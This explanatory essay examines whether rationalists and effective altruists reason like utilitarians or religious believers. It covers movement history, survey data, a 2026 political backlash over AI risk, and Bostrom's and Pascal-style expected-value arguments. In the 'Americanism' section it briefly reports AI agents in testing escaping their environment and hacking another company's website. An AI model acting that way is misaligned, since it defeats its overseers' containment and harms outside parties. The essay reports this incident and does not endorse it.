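# Do Rationalists and Effective Altruists Reason Like Utilitarians or Like Religious Believers?

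## Who are the rationalists and effective altruists, and how do they reason?

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who want to reason better and who found one another through a few blogs in the late 2000s. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources, and then act on what they find. The two movements share members and a vocabulary, and both did much to spread the idea that artificial intelligence could end humanity. Critics say that their thinking is utilitarianism taken to extremes, or a religion in secular form, or both. ("Rationalist" in this sense has no connection with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes.)

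### Where the movements came from

The worry about AI is older than the rationalist community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and AI researcher, ran a mailing list called SL4 for transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology. According to *History of Less Wrong*, an account on the community's own wiki, he grew frustrated with how badly its members reasoned, tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and began working on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research needed, hoping to create a culture that would keep producing researchers. So he built the community partly to serve a goal he already had. A critic could conclude that he was recruiting followers for a doctrine, but he may also have wanted colleagues who could check his work.

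In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's essays from the next three years became the Sequences, the community's founding texts. They cover topics from cognitive biases to quantum physics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are), and one part is titled "How to Actually Change Your Mind". In February 2009 his posts became the first material for the forum LessWrong, some of whose early users came from SL4, according to *History of Less Wrong*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote there, later started the blog Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten.

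In the essay *Rat Traps* (2024), Sheon Han, a former regular reader of these blogs, found "something occultic" in the Sequences despite their scientific language. The Sequences are still widely read. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of them, while about one in ten had never looked at them or never heard of them. The most common way of finding the forum was through Yudkowsky's fan-fiction novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

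Effective altruism began in Oxford with a focus on global poverty. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012 as an umbrella for two existing projects: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a share of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The philosopher Peter Singer, who had argued since the 1970s that people in rich countries ought to give far more to the distant poor, influenced both projects. He remains influential in the movement. Among 220 people in the 2024 EA Survey who described the book, article or blog post that first led them to it, 35% named Singer, 19% MacAskill and under 4% Yudkowsky.

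Concern about AI came into effective altruism partly through the rationalists. In the 2014 survey, 39% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, more than from any other source. That share has since fallen to single digits while effective altruists have given AI increasing priority, so recruits from the forum can't account for the whole change. In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause. By 2024, AI risk was about level with it, with 35% of respondents rating AI risk a top priority and 30% rating global health and poverty one.

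The two communities overlap heavily but unevenly. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 28.2% of respondents called themselves members of the effective altruism community and another 34.7% answered "sorta". A year later the figures were 26.0% and 30.6%. The tie looks weaker among effective altruists, only about a fifth of whom say LessWrong mattered in getting them involved.

### Five habits

A **credence** is a degree of belief stated as a probability. Most people would say that a bill will probably pass, while a rationalist might say it has a 70% chance. Stating beliefs as numbers lets people check them against results. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance turn out to be true, and the same holds for other probabilities. P(doom) is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

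The probabilities people state can be inaccurate. In 2024 the census organiser, who posts as Screwtape, asked respondents to guess the number of interconnected rail stations in greater Tokyo and give the probability that their guess was within 10% of the truth. The average probability was about 20%, but none of the roughly 240 people who answered came within 10% of the correct figure, 882. Screwtape blamed a badly chosen question, and a single question is a poor test of calibration when everybody lacks the same knowledge. Still, stating probabilities made the error easier to see than if people had only said "I have a rough idea".

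**Updating by Bayes' rule.** Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a credence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

Screwtape's 2025 census included a problem about a cancer test that comes back positive for 8% of people without the disease. Suppose also that 1% of the people who take the test have the cancer, and that the test detects 90% of cases. Of 1,000 people tested, 10 have the cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 79 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 88 chance of having the cancer, or about 10%. That is ten times the starting probability of 1%, but far below what most people expect. If a second, independent test were also positive, the probability would rise to about 56%.

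The probabilities in this example come from counts of patients. There is no such count of civilisations that built advanced AI, so anyone estimating P(doom) has to use judgment to set both the starting credence and the weight of each piece of evidence. Bayes' rule keeps these judgments consistent with one another but can't supply them.

Another of Screwtape's experiments tested whether respondents' forecasts were consistent. Some respondents gave separate forecasts for two events, one involving President Trump's tariffs and the other spending cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Others gave the probability that both would happen. Two events together can never be more likely than either alone, yet the average was 25.9% for the pair and 23.1% for the cuts alone. With only about a hundred people in each group, the gap could easily be chance, and the two medians were the same.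 The result therefore doesn't establish whether respondents made the classic error of judging two events together more likely than one of them alone.

To compare options by **expected value**, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If one programme will certainly save 10 lives, and another has a 20% chance of saving 100 and an 80% chance of saving nobody, their expected values are 10 and 20 lives. Someone who goes by expected value picks the second programme, even though it will probably save nobody.

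The method requires putting very different goods on one scale, and rationalists rather enjoy doing this. The 2025 census asked respondents to value a sports car in months of vacation and in random human lives. Screwtape wanted to see whether each person's exchange rates were consistent with one another, because he regards self-consistent values as part of rationality. Many outsiders would find the question about lives indecent before they even considered how hard it was to answer.

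**Scope sensitivity** means caring about how many are affected. A donor who would give $80 to save 2,000 birds from an oil spill, and the same $80 to save 200,000, is responding to the image of an oil-soaked bird and ignoring the number. Rationalists and effective altruists regard this as an error that people should train themselves to avoid. They think the donor should give more to save more birds, though not necessarily a hundred times more, since a donor's money is limited.

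Rationalists and effective altruists use "**taking ideas seriously**" to mean acting on a conclusion once convinced of it, even a strange one, and not just agreeing with it. For example, a student who comes to believe that AI is the greatest danger of the century takes the idea seriously by dropping medicine for AI safety research.

This way of reasoning is more of an ideal than a description of what they do. In the 2024 census, respondents gave cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them, an average 22% chance of working (the median was 10%). That is a large chance of escaping death if one believes it, yet only 5% had signed up or were finishing the paperwork. Another 20% would have liked to sign up but hadn't got round to it. People can also announce an "update" without having revised anything. Han complains that "updating" and "Bayesian" have spread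 through Silicon Valley and are repeated until they mean very little.

### Consequentialism, utilitarianism and longtermism

None of these habits is a moral theory. A Catholic hospital could use Bayes' rule to diagnose patients and expected value to set its budget. The charge of utilitarianism is about what a person counts as valuable, and whether anything besides value may decide what to do.

- Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are.
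- Utilitarianism is the form of consequentialism that counts only well-being, adds it up, and weighs everyone's equally.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the overriding one.

Suppose a donor has promised a village $1 million for a clinic that would save 100 lives. She then learns that the same money would save 150 lives in another country, or would pay for research that slightly lowers the chance of a pandemic ending civilisation. If she thinks promises bind whatever the results, she pays the village. If she is a consequentialist, she judges only by results, but she may value results other than well-being, such as the survival of the village's language, and so may still pay the village. A utilitarian counts only well-being, and would send the money abroad unless breaking the promise would do more harm than saving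 50 more people would do good. A longtermist would consider the pandemic research most seriously, because it protects everyone who might live in later centuries, and they could vastly outnumber everyone alive now.

People can hold these views in more combinations than critics sometimes recognize. Someone can be a longtermist out of duty to their descendants without being a utilitarian, and a utilitarian can reject longtermism because they think nobody can predict effects a thousand years off. Fear of AI requires neither view, because anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few decades has enough reason to worry about people already alive. About six in ten respondents to recent LessWrong censuses lean toward consequentialism, but that is the broadest of the three categories, so it is unclear how many of them are utilitarians.

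### Three things called "reasoning"

People on both sides of this dispute use "reasoning" to mean what the movements believe, how their members form and revise beliefs, and how their groups live. Claims about each of these require different evidence.

Surveys and the movements' own writings are good evidence of what members believe but weak evidence of how they revise their beliefs, because respondents tend to report the habits they admire. Studying revision requires a record over time of how members' forecasts turned out and which positions they dropped, or refused to drop, under criticism. Evidence about group life comes mostly from reporters, researchers and former members, and the worst cases get most of the attention.

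Whether a group's beliefs are true, how it reached them, and how it treats its members are largely separate questions. A group could reach a true belief about AI by careful argument and still treat its members badly, or it could be kind and open but wrong about AI.

### How many there are, and who answers the surveys

Neither group has a membership list. The best-known estimate for effective altruism is from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which in 2020 put the number of active effective altruists at 6,500, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000, according to a commenter in the forum discussion *What is the size of the EA community?* The researchers estimated that about 2,315 of them were highly engaged, because 926 highly engaged people had answered their survey and they assumed it had reached 40% of such people. The estimate is old, and the movement has since shrunk and then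 grown. Participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 20 to 25% in 2025, according to the Centre's *Building sustainable momentum*.

The only figures for the number of rationalists are counts of survey responses, which depend heavily on how much the organisers advertise. The LessWrong census drew 3,083 people in 2016, 61 in 2020, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Alexander's blog has a far larger audience, and Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses, but many subscribers simply like the writing.

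The latest surveys with detailed published results describe two young, mostly white and mostly male groups:

| | LessWrong census, 2024 | EA Survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 279 | 2,078 |
| Median age | 31 | 31 |
| Men | 81% | 69% |
| White | 82% | 75% |
| Students | 19% | 23% |
| Politics | 36% liberal, 28% libertarian, 18% social democrat | 70% left or centre-left, 7% libertarian |

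More than half of the LessWrong respondents work or study in computing, 15% of them in AI. About 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

A newer LessWrong census opened on December 7, 2025 and ran into January. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape allotted 15 questions to probabilities and 5 to demographics, and hoped to test respondents' rationality more ambitiously than before. He planned to publish an analysis in late January 2026, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of such posts, listed no results as of June 2026, so this section uses the 2024 figures.

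All of these respondents chose to take part, and there are signs that this skewed the samples. In the 2024 census, 27% of respondents had written a post that LessWrong's moderators marked for the front page. As Screwtape acknowledged, that can't be true of the forum's readers as a whole. In the EA Survey, 8.4% of respondents had first heard of the movement through Astral Codex Ten, but the share drops to 4.6% without those who reached the survey through that blog.

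Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged effective altruists are less likely to answer the survey, and they also care less about AI. They would give about 30% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 39% among the highly engaged. The published averages therefore probably overstate how much the ordinary effective altruist worries about AI, though they may be closer to the views of the people who run the organisations.

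## Who compares them to a religion or to extreme utilitarians, and what is claimed?

The comparison with religion is older than the rationalist community. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He used the word "singularity" for the point beyond which nobody could foresee events. Five years later Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science-fiction writer, had a character in *The Cassini Division* dismiss the idea as "the Rapture for nerds". Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture Christ will lift the faithful to heaven before the world's final troubles.

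MacLeod was mocking people who hoped machines would make them immortal, and the young Yudkowsky shared much of that hope. Critics now use the same joke on people who expect machines to kill everyone. The critics may be right that it fits both groups because both are waiting for a single event to end history, or it may fit almost anyone who makes large claims about the future.

### From a joke to a charge

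Yudkowsky took up the comparison himself in a December 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult", which likens cultishness to heat that seeps into a house when the air conditioner stops running. He thought that groups with an unusual goal drift towards cultishness whether the goal is good, bad or silly, and that calling the goal "rationality" doesn't prevent this. He wanted his own readers to keep resisting the drift. The essay is weak evidence both for critics, who can quote its title as a confession, and for admirers, who can cite it as proof that the community was on its guard. People who can describe a failing in detail often have it anyway.

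Ten years later Tyler Cowen, an economist at the same university as Robin Hanson, made a much friendlier version of the charge. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that the rationality community was just another kind of religion, and that he would like it better if it called itself the irrationality community. He objected to its members' belief that they had found the objective point of view, not to its being a religion. Cowen seems to have used "religion" to mean a culture whose members don't recognize it as one.

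The charge of utilitarianism developed separately, mostly among philosophers and essayists such as Alice Crary and Erik Hoel. It reached a wider public after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had called himself a utilitarian and was effective altruism's best-known donor. A judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud, and critics of the movement have brought him up ever since.

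In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World". He described an "AI risk cult", compared it to the apocalyptic sects of earlier centuries, and asked what hypothesis its members were testing and what observation would prove them wrong. Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI and he wanted to head off regulation, but his question about proof is fair whether or not the group resembles a cult.

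Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, applied the comparison to both sides. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within days. Farrell wrote in *The Economist* that December that the quarrel between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up resembled a religious schism. Both camps had inherited the idea of the singularity, and they disagreed about whether to welcome it. On that reading Andreessen belongs to the same church as the people he called a cult. (Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres cast the net wider still with "TESCREAL", an acronym that puts both camps in one family with transhumanism and several other movements.)

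By August 2025, critics were looking at how rationalists lived as well as what they believed. That month, Cade Metz wrote in *The New York Times* about Silicon Valley's "techno-religion" and described Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus where rationalists hold their gatherings. Earlier that year, the word "cult" had appeared in headlines about killings that police linked to the Zizians, a small breakaway group.

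### The argument reaches Washington

Peter Thiel, an investor who once helped fund Yudkowsky's research institute, gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. He argued that the Antichrist would win power by frightening people with talk of catastrophe and promising them safety. *The Washington Post*, which obtained recordings, reported that he named Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples of such a figure. Thiel is a Christian and seems to have meant this more or less literally, whereas other critics use religious language as a metaphor for error.

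David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, focused more on funding than on doctrine. By November 2025 he was attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes as a supposed well-funded network that includes several former Biden officials. Some conservatives began to suspect their own allies. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) raised the possibility that Humans First, a group that wants careful AI regulation, was a conservative front for effective altruists. The group's leader, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Trump supporter.

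### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic knowledge, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives admit this fear in private but soften it for the press. He wanted the labs to agree on a slower pace or accept a temporary ban on some advances. The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that the posts had reached 100 million people within two days.

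Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger also admitted the company had no plan yet for solving the problem. In a post that the conservative site RedState reprinted in *Trump: 'Sick Conspiracy' Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That period runs to 2036, which is later than Coxon's deadline.

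Coxon left Anthropic before any of his equity vested, so he had no shares to promote. He had stayed four months of the required six, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports from the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, a detail most retellings leave out. He feared that it would do so as the race grew tighter, so he was making a forecast, not reporting misconduct.

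Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has disputed Yudkowsky's fears since at least 2010, at first largely accepted the story. After looking into it, he concluded in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had long believed in AI doom and already belonged to an organised movement when he joined the labs. He also concluded that the movement helped to stage Coxon's exit, though he grants that the fear seems heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon is a poor example of a programmer frightened by his own work. Hubinger's reply still confirms what people inside the company believe, whatever Coxon's past. As for the staging, thousands of people who already agree with one another will share a post like his at the same moment even if nobody has planned it.

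The same suspicion brought effective altruism to the attention of many people on the American right. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican recalls that conservative accounts on X began tracing the money behind the groups calling for a slowdown and kept finding the movement's name.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism"), Peter Singer begins his account of the calls for slower AI development in July, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company's website. Three days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of rival labs soon said much the same. Conspiracy theories about these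 warnings tend to omit that they followed an actual incident.

Trump responded on September 14 with a series of posts. He called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" like the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes another post, in which he claimed that the same people had earlier predicted that climate change would end the world. Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the wave of alarm was a "psyop" tied to the election season.

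Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters everyone had seen this movie before, with the media getting worked up and people hearing that they will all be dead in ten years. This argument from past false alarms is more serious than the word "hoax", but its strength depends on whether the earlier alarms resemble this one.

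In these posts Trump attacked the warnings and the people giving them, while his officials attacked effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of the president saluting. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) says the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy. The administration also had a more ordinary grievance against Anthropic, which had refused to let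 the military use its models for some purposes and which the Pentagon had barred from government work.

The fullest published statement of the administration's case is a memo by a Trump political adviser who works outside the White House. The memo began circulating in the White House in the week of September 21, and Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy, which they report on in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser portrays effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group that puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

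"Cultish" describes how a group behaves, while the rest of that list describes a moral theory and gets it slightly wrong. Giving everyone equal weight does not mean putting foreigners above citizens, though the difference may not matter to a citizen who loses a grant to a cause abroad.

The adviser also says Amodei helped build the movement. Amodei says he isn't a member, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, says she doesn't identify with the term. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, is a leading effective altruist who works at the company, and *Time* found deep ties to the movement among its early staff and funders. The denials can be sincere even if the ties are real, and neither is evidence of whether Amodei's arguments about AI are good.

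People outside the movement share this fear. In a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Few of them can be effective altruists, given how small the movement is. Popular fears can be mistaken, but this one is no longer fringe.

### The Economist separates the charges

*The Economist*'s October 2026 cover leader, *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, is more careful than most recent attacks because it judges the two charges separately. It calls the talk of fanatics and cults "too crude". It praises the movement's charities, its willingness to debate anything, and its repeated success in predicting the rapid progress of AI. It adds that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that appeared on effective altruist blogs years ago.

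They worry far more about the moral arithmetic. They argue that nobody can do calculations about billions of people and the distant future when the number of people, the path of technology and the discount rate (how much less a later benefit counts than a present one) are all uncertain. They also object that extinction is so bad that, in a crude calculation, even a small chance of it outweighs the needs of people alive today. Someone who adds up the interests of billions, they say, can lose sight of the dignity of a single neighbour. They mention the French Revolution and Lenin, but concede that effective altruists are unlikely to revive the guillotine. Their fear is that a small group in Silicon Valley will control AI and trust nobody else with it.

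Some of these claims are weakly supported. The writers report that "some" effective altruists value insect life above human life in aggregate, but don't say how many do or whether they act on it. The objection about small chances applies to anyone who would still put AI ahead of malaria if the chance of extinction were one in a billion, but not to Hubinger, because 10% is not a small chance.

These objections reflect a disagreement about what to do when a plausible argument leads to a repugnant conclusion. The editorial argues that such an argument must contain a hidden mistake. Effective altruists are more willing to doubt the feeling of repugnance, and can reply that many people once felt it about interracial marriage. Both policies sometimes fail. Someone who always trusts the argument has no protection against a clever bad one, but rejecting every repugnant conclusion makes it impossible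 to learn that a common prejudice is wrong.

Effective altruists have answered some of the criticism. Singer, who at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire, points to GiveWell, whose donors have directed more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends. GiveWell estimates that this money will save over 340,000 lives, or one for roughly every $7,600. Singer admits that some members think preventing the loss of all future generations should come before everything else, and he believes this part of the movement angered the administration.

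In *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that global health still receives much more money than AI. AFP also spoke to Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the movement's October conference in New York, who had found its turn to AI off-putting and now says he was "totally wrong about it". The article doesn't include what changed his mind, so readers can't judge whether this was an update, as an effective altruist would call it, or a conversion, as a critic would.

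### The same words for different ends

Critics on the left mostly object to wealth and power. An essayist in The New Republic describes effective altruism as a moral excuse for getting rich, and Yudkowsky as a man who sees himself "in a messianic light". The evidence for the second claim is a social media exchange in which Scott Alexander compared Yudkowsky to Jesus. Yudkowsky answered with an imaginary conversation in which he condescends to Christ, which could have been either vanity or a joke.

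The essayist's example of utilitarian reasoning is better. In it, a programme that finds jobs for former prisoners costs $10,000 a week, and the same money spent on mosquito nets might save as many as eight lives, so a strict effective altruist could conclude that the job programme does harm. At GiveWell's average cost per life saved, the money would save one life, perhaps two, but the example still works because even one life is a lot compared with a week of job placements.

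Conservative critics are more worried about loyalty. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* calls the movement a "secular cult" and complains that it subordinates God, family and country to "utilitarian arithmetic". The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* sets the ethics aside and objects to recruitment, particularly by graduates whom the Centre for Effective Altruism pays to organise on campus. It alleges that these graduates pass themselves off as students, a claim specific enough to check, unlike the *New York Post*'s phrase "wacky cult".

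Other conservatives compare the movement to communism. In *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, James Erwin likens its concern for all mankind to communist slogans. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, has likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Critics can call almost any demanding belief a religion or a form of communism, so we learn little from the label alone.

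A few critics handle their evidence more carefully than readers would expect from their headlines. DataRepublican reads a set of figures from Rethink Priorities as giving 32 shrimp the same moral weight as one human, but concedes in the same post that the researchers do not present the figures as ratios of absolute worth.

In the AI industry, opponents of a slowdown usually want to keep building. Andreessen and Sacks have made their careers in technology investment. Curi and Caputo also quote a Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company and calls the movement's beliefs "crazy" and "dangerous", so the hostility isn't only partisan. Anthropic also has an interest, since it sells AI and was preparing to go public while its chief executive warned about the technology. These interests help explain who takes up an accusation and when, but we can't tell from them whether it is true.

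### Four claims to test

Apart from the insults and the guesses about motive, most of the accusations amount to four claims that evidence could support or undermine.

| Claim | What critics point to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The moral theory is utilitarian | Equal weight for strangers, animals and future people; lives saved per dollar as the measure of a charity | Members who respect promises, rights or family duties even when the sums favour breaking them |
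| The expectation of catastrophe is apocalyptic | One decisive event, coming soon, that ends or transforms the world | Forecasts with wide ranges, several routes to harm and a good chance that nothing of the kind happens |
| The groups are religious or cultish in form | Revered founders and texts, recruitment of students, heavy demands on members' money and private lives | Open disputes with leaders, and members who leave without losing friends or work |
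| Members hold their beliefs against the evidence | No agreed observation that would prove them wrong; failed predictions that change nothing | Forecasts that came true, and positions that members gave up under criticism |

These claims are separate, though critics often treat proof of one as proof of the rest. A researcher may expect catastrophe by 2030 but live alone, belong to no group and believe that promises are sacred. Andreessen's question about what would prove the fear wrong applies to that researcher as much as to anyone at Lighthaven.

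## Where does expected-value reasoning about human extinction lead?

Critics who accuse effective altruists of taking utilitarianism to extremes often have in mind an argument by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford. He began, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by asking how many lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could.

Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about ten trillion (10^13) stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, then 10^23 people could be alive at once. A century of delay in colonizing the supercluster would lose roughly that many potential lives, or more than ten trillion every second. If future minds ran on computers, he put the loss at 10^29 lives a second.

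Bostrom went on to argue that safety matters far more than speed, although his argument up to that point would suggest that a utilitarian should put speeding up technology ahead of almost everything else. People today could bring the settlement of space forward by a few decades at most, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last, whereas extinction would prevent it altogether. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, and told utilitarians to make reducing that risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. According to the EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Astronomical waste*, people who use that phrase now usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, rather than its original sense of the loss from expanding late.

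### One millionth of one percentage point

Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), showed that the argument doesn't need space travel. It goes like this:

1. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time.
2. If each person lives for about a century, that makes room for 10^9 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^16 future lives.
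3. Two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life is worth the same whenever it is lived.
4. Suppose someone can lower the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8.
5. The expected gain is 10^-8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or a hundred million lives.

A probability of 10^-8 is roughly the chance of tossing 27 heads in a row. Yet by this calculation, reducing the risk of extinction by that amount is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people for certain.

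Bostrom also gave a version with computer minds, in which the future could hold 10^52 lives. He allowed only a 1% chance that this estimate was right, and considered cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He valued that reduction at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His inputs multiply out to 10^30, which is ten billion times larger. His conclusion is the same with either figure, which may be what unsettles people about such calculations.

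The third step contains the utilitarian part of the argument. Many people think we have strong duties to those who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, but no duty to bring extra happy people into existence. They can still regard extinction as a catastrophe, but they won't count 10^16 victims. The fifth step relies on expected value, and a person could accept everything before it and still refuse to let a chance of 10^-8 determine what they do.

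Bostrom was more careful than one would guess from his numbers. He proposed "maxipok", the principle that people should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, but he described it as a rule of thumb and said there are other moral ends. In a note he conceded that extremely small chances raise unsolved problems. He also warned that people could use speculative talk of risk to excuse aggression or the loss of civil liberties.

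### The mugger

The best-known problem with tiny chances comes from the French mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued over 350 years ago that it is prudent to believe in God, because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs whatever a believer gives up. A common reply is that for every god who rewards believers, one can imagine another who rewards only atheists. Both belief and atheism then offer a chance of an infinite reward, so comparing their expected rewards is no help in choosing between them.

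Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) replaces the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this mathematical notation, 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power (about 7.6 trillion), and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

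The stranger is almost certainly lying, but Yudkowsky saw that a common way of formalising Occam's razor doesn't let us give the threat a probability small enough to cancel the stakes. Under this rule, a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest computer program that describes it gets longer. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so the mugger can increase the threat enormously by adding one arrow, while the probability barely falls. The stakes are also finite, so there is no reason to expect the opposite possibilities to cancel exactly, as people hope they do with Pascal's gods.

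Yudkowsky posed Pascal's mugging as an unsolved problem in AI design. A person would dismiss the mugger, but a machine that strictly maximized expected value might sacrifice the Earth to him. Yudkowsky invited philosophers to find a solution and wrote, "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars". He has since said that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large effects at all. It is wrong to say that rationalists believe one should pay the mugger, although it is fair to say that they share the way of thinking that creates the problem.

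### Fifty thousand good deals

Refusing to pay is easy, but finding a general rule that permits it is surprisingly hard. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. That looks like an excellent trade, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years, again multiplying the probability by 0.999, and you accept that too.

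Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and hardly changes the risk. After 693 trades you have an even chance of living for 10^693 years. After 50,000 you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works less than once in 10^21 tries, and you die that night. (Bankman-Fried once told Tyler Cowen that he would keep taking bets much like these.)

The general proof is short. Suppose that for any prize you could win, there is always a bigger one that would make up for a very slight fall in your chance of winning. Then, starting from a certainty, you can make a chain of such trades and bring the probability as close to zero as you like. Suppose also that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. It follows that the last ticket is better than the first. So every theory of how to value risky prospects has at least one of these features:

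- **Recklessness.** For any certain good, however great, and any chance, however small, there is some finite prize that makes the gamble better.
- **Timidity.** At some point no increase in the prize, however large, justifies even a minute reduction in the chance of winning it.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call **fanaticism**, which is preferring any chance of a good, however tiny, to a certain modest good if the uncertain good is large enough. A utilitarian who adds up lives without limit and goes by expected value is committed to it. So are many people who aren't utilitarians, because giving extra weight to equality or to the worst off doesn't limit how good an outcome can be.

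### What it costs to refuse

One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value, or the weight we give it in decisions, has an upper limit. After some number of happy years, more of them add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas test this view with two gambles on a coin flip. In the first, heads gives you 10^10 years of happy life and tails gives you an hour of misery. In the second, heads gives you 10^80 years and tails gives you an hour and one second of misery. If 10^10 years already brings you close enough to the limit, you have to choose the first gamble, giving up a chance at 10^70 times as many happy years to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

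A limit on the value of the whole world has a stranger result, because how much good you can do then depends on how much good already exists, including in places you can't affect. If distant galaxies have been full of happy people for ages, the total may be near its limit, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would add little to it.

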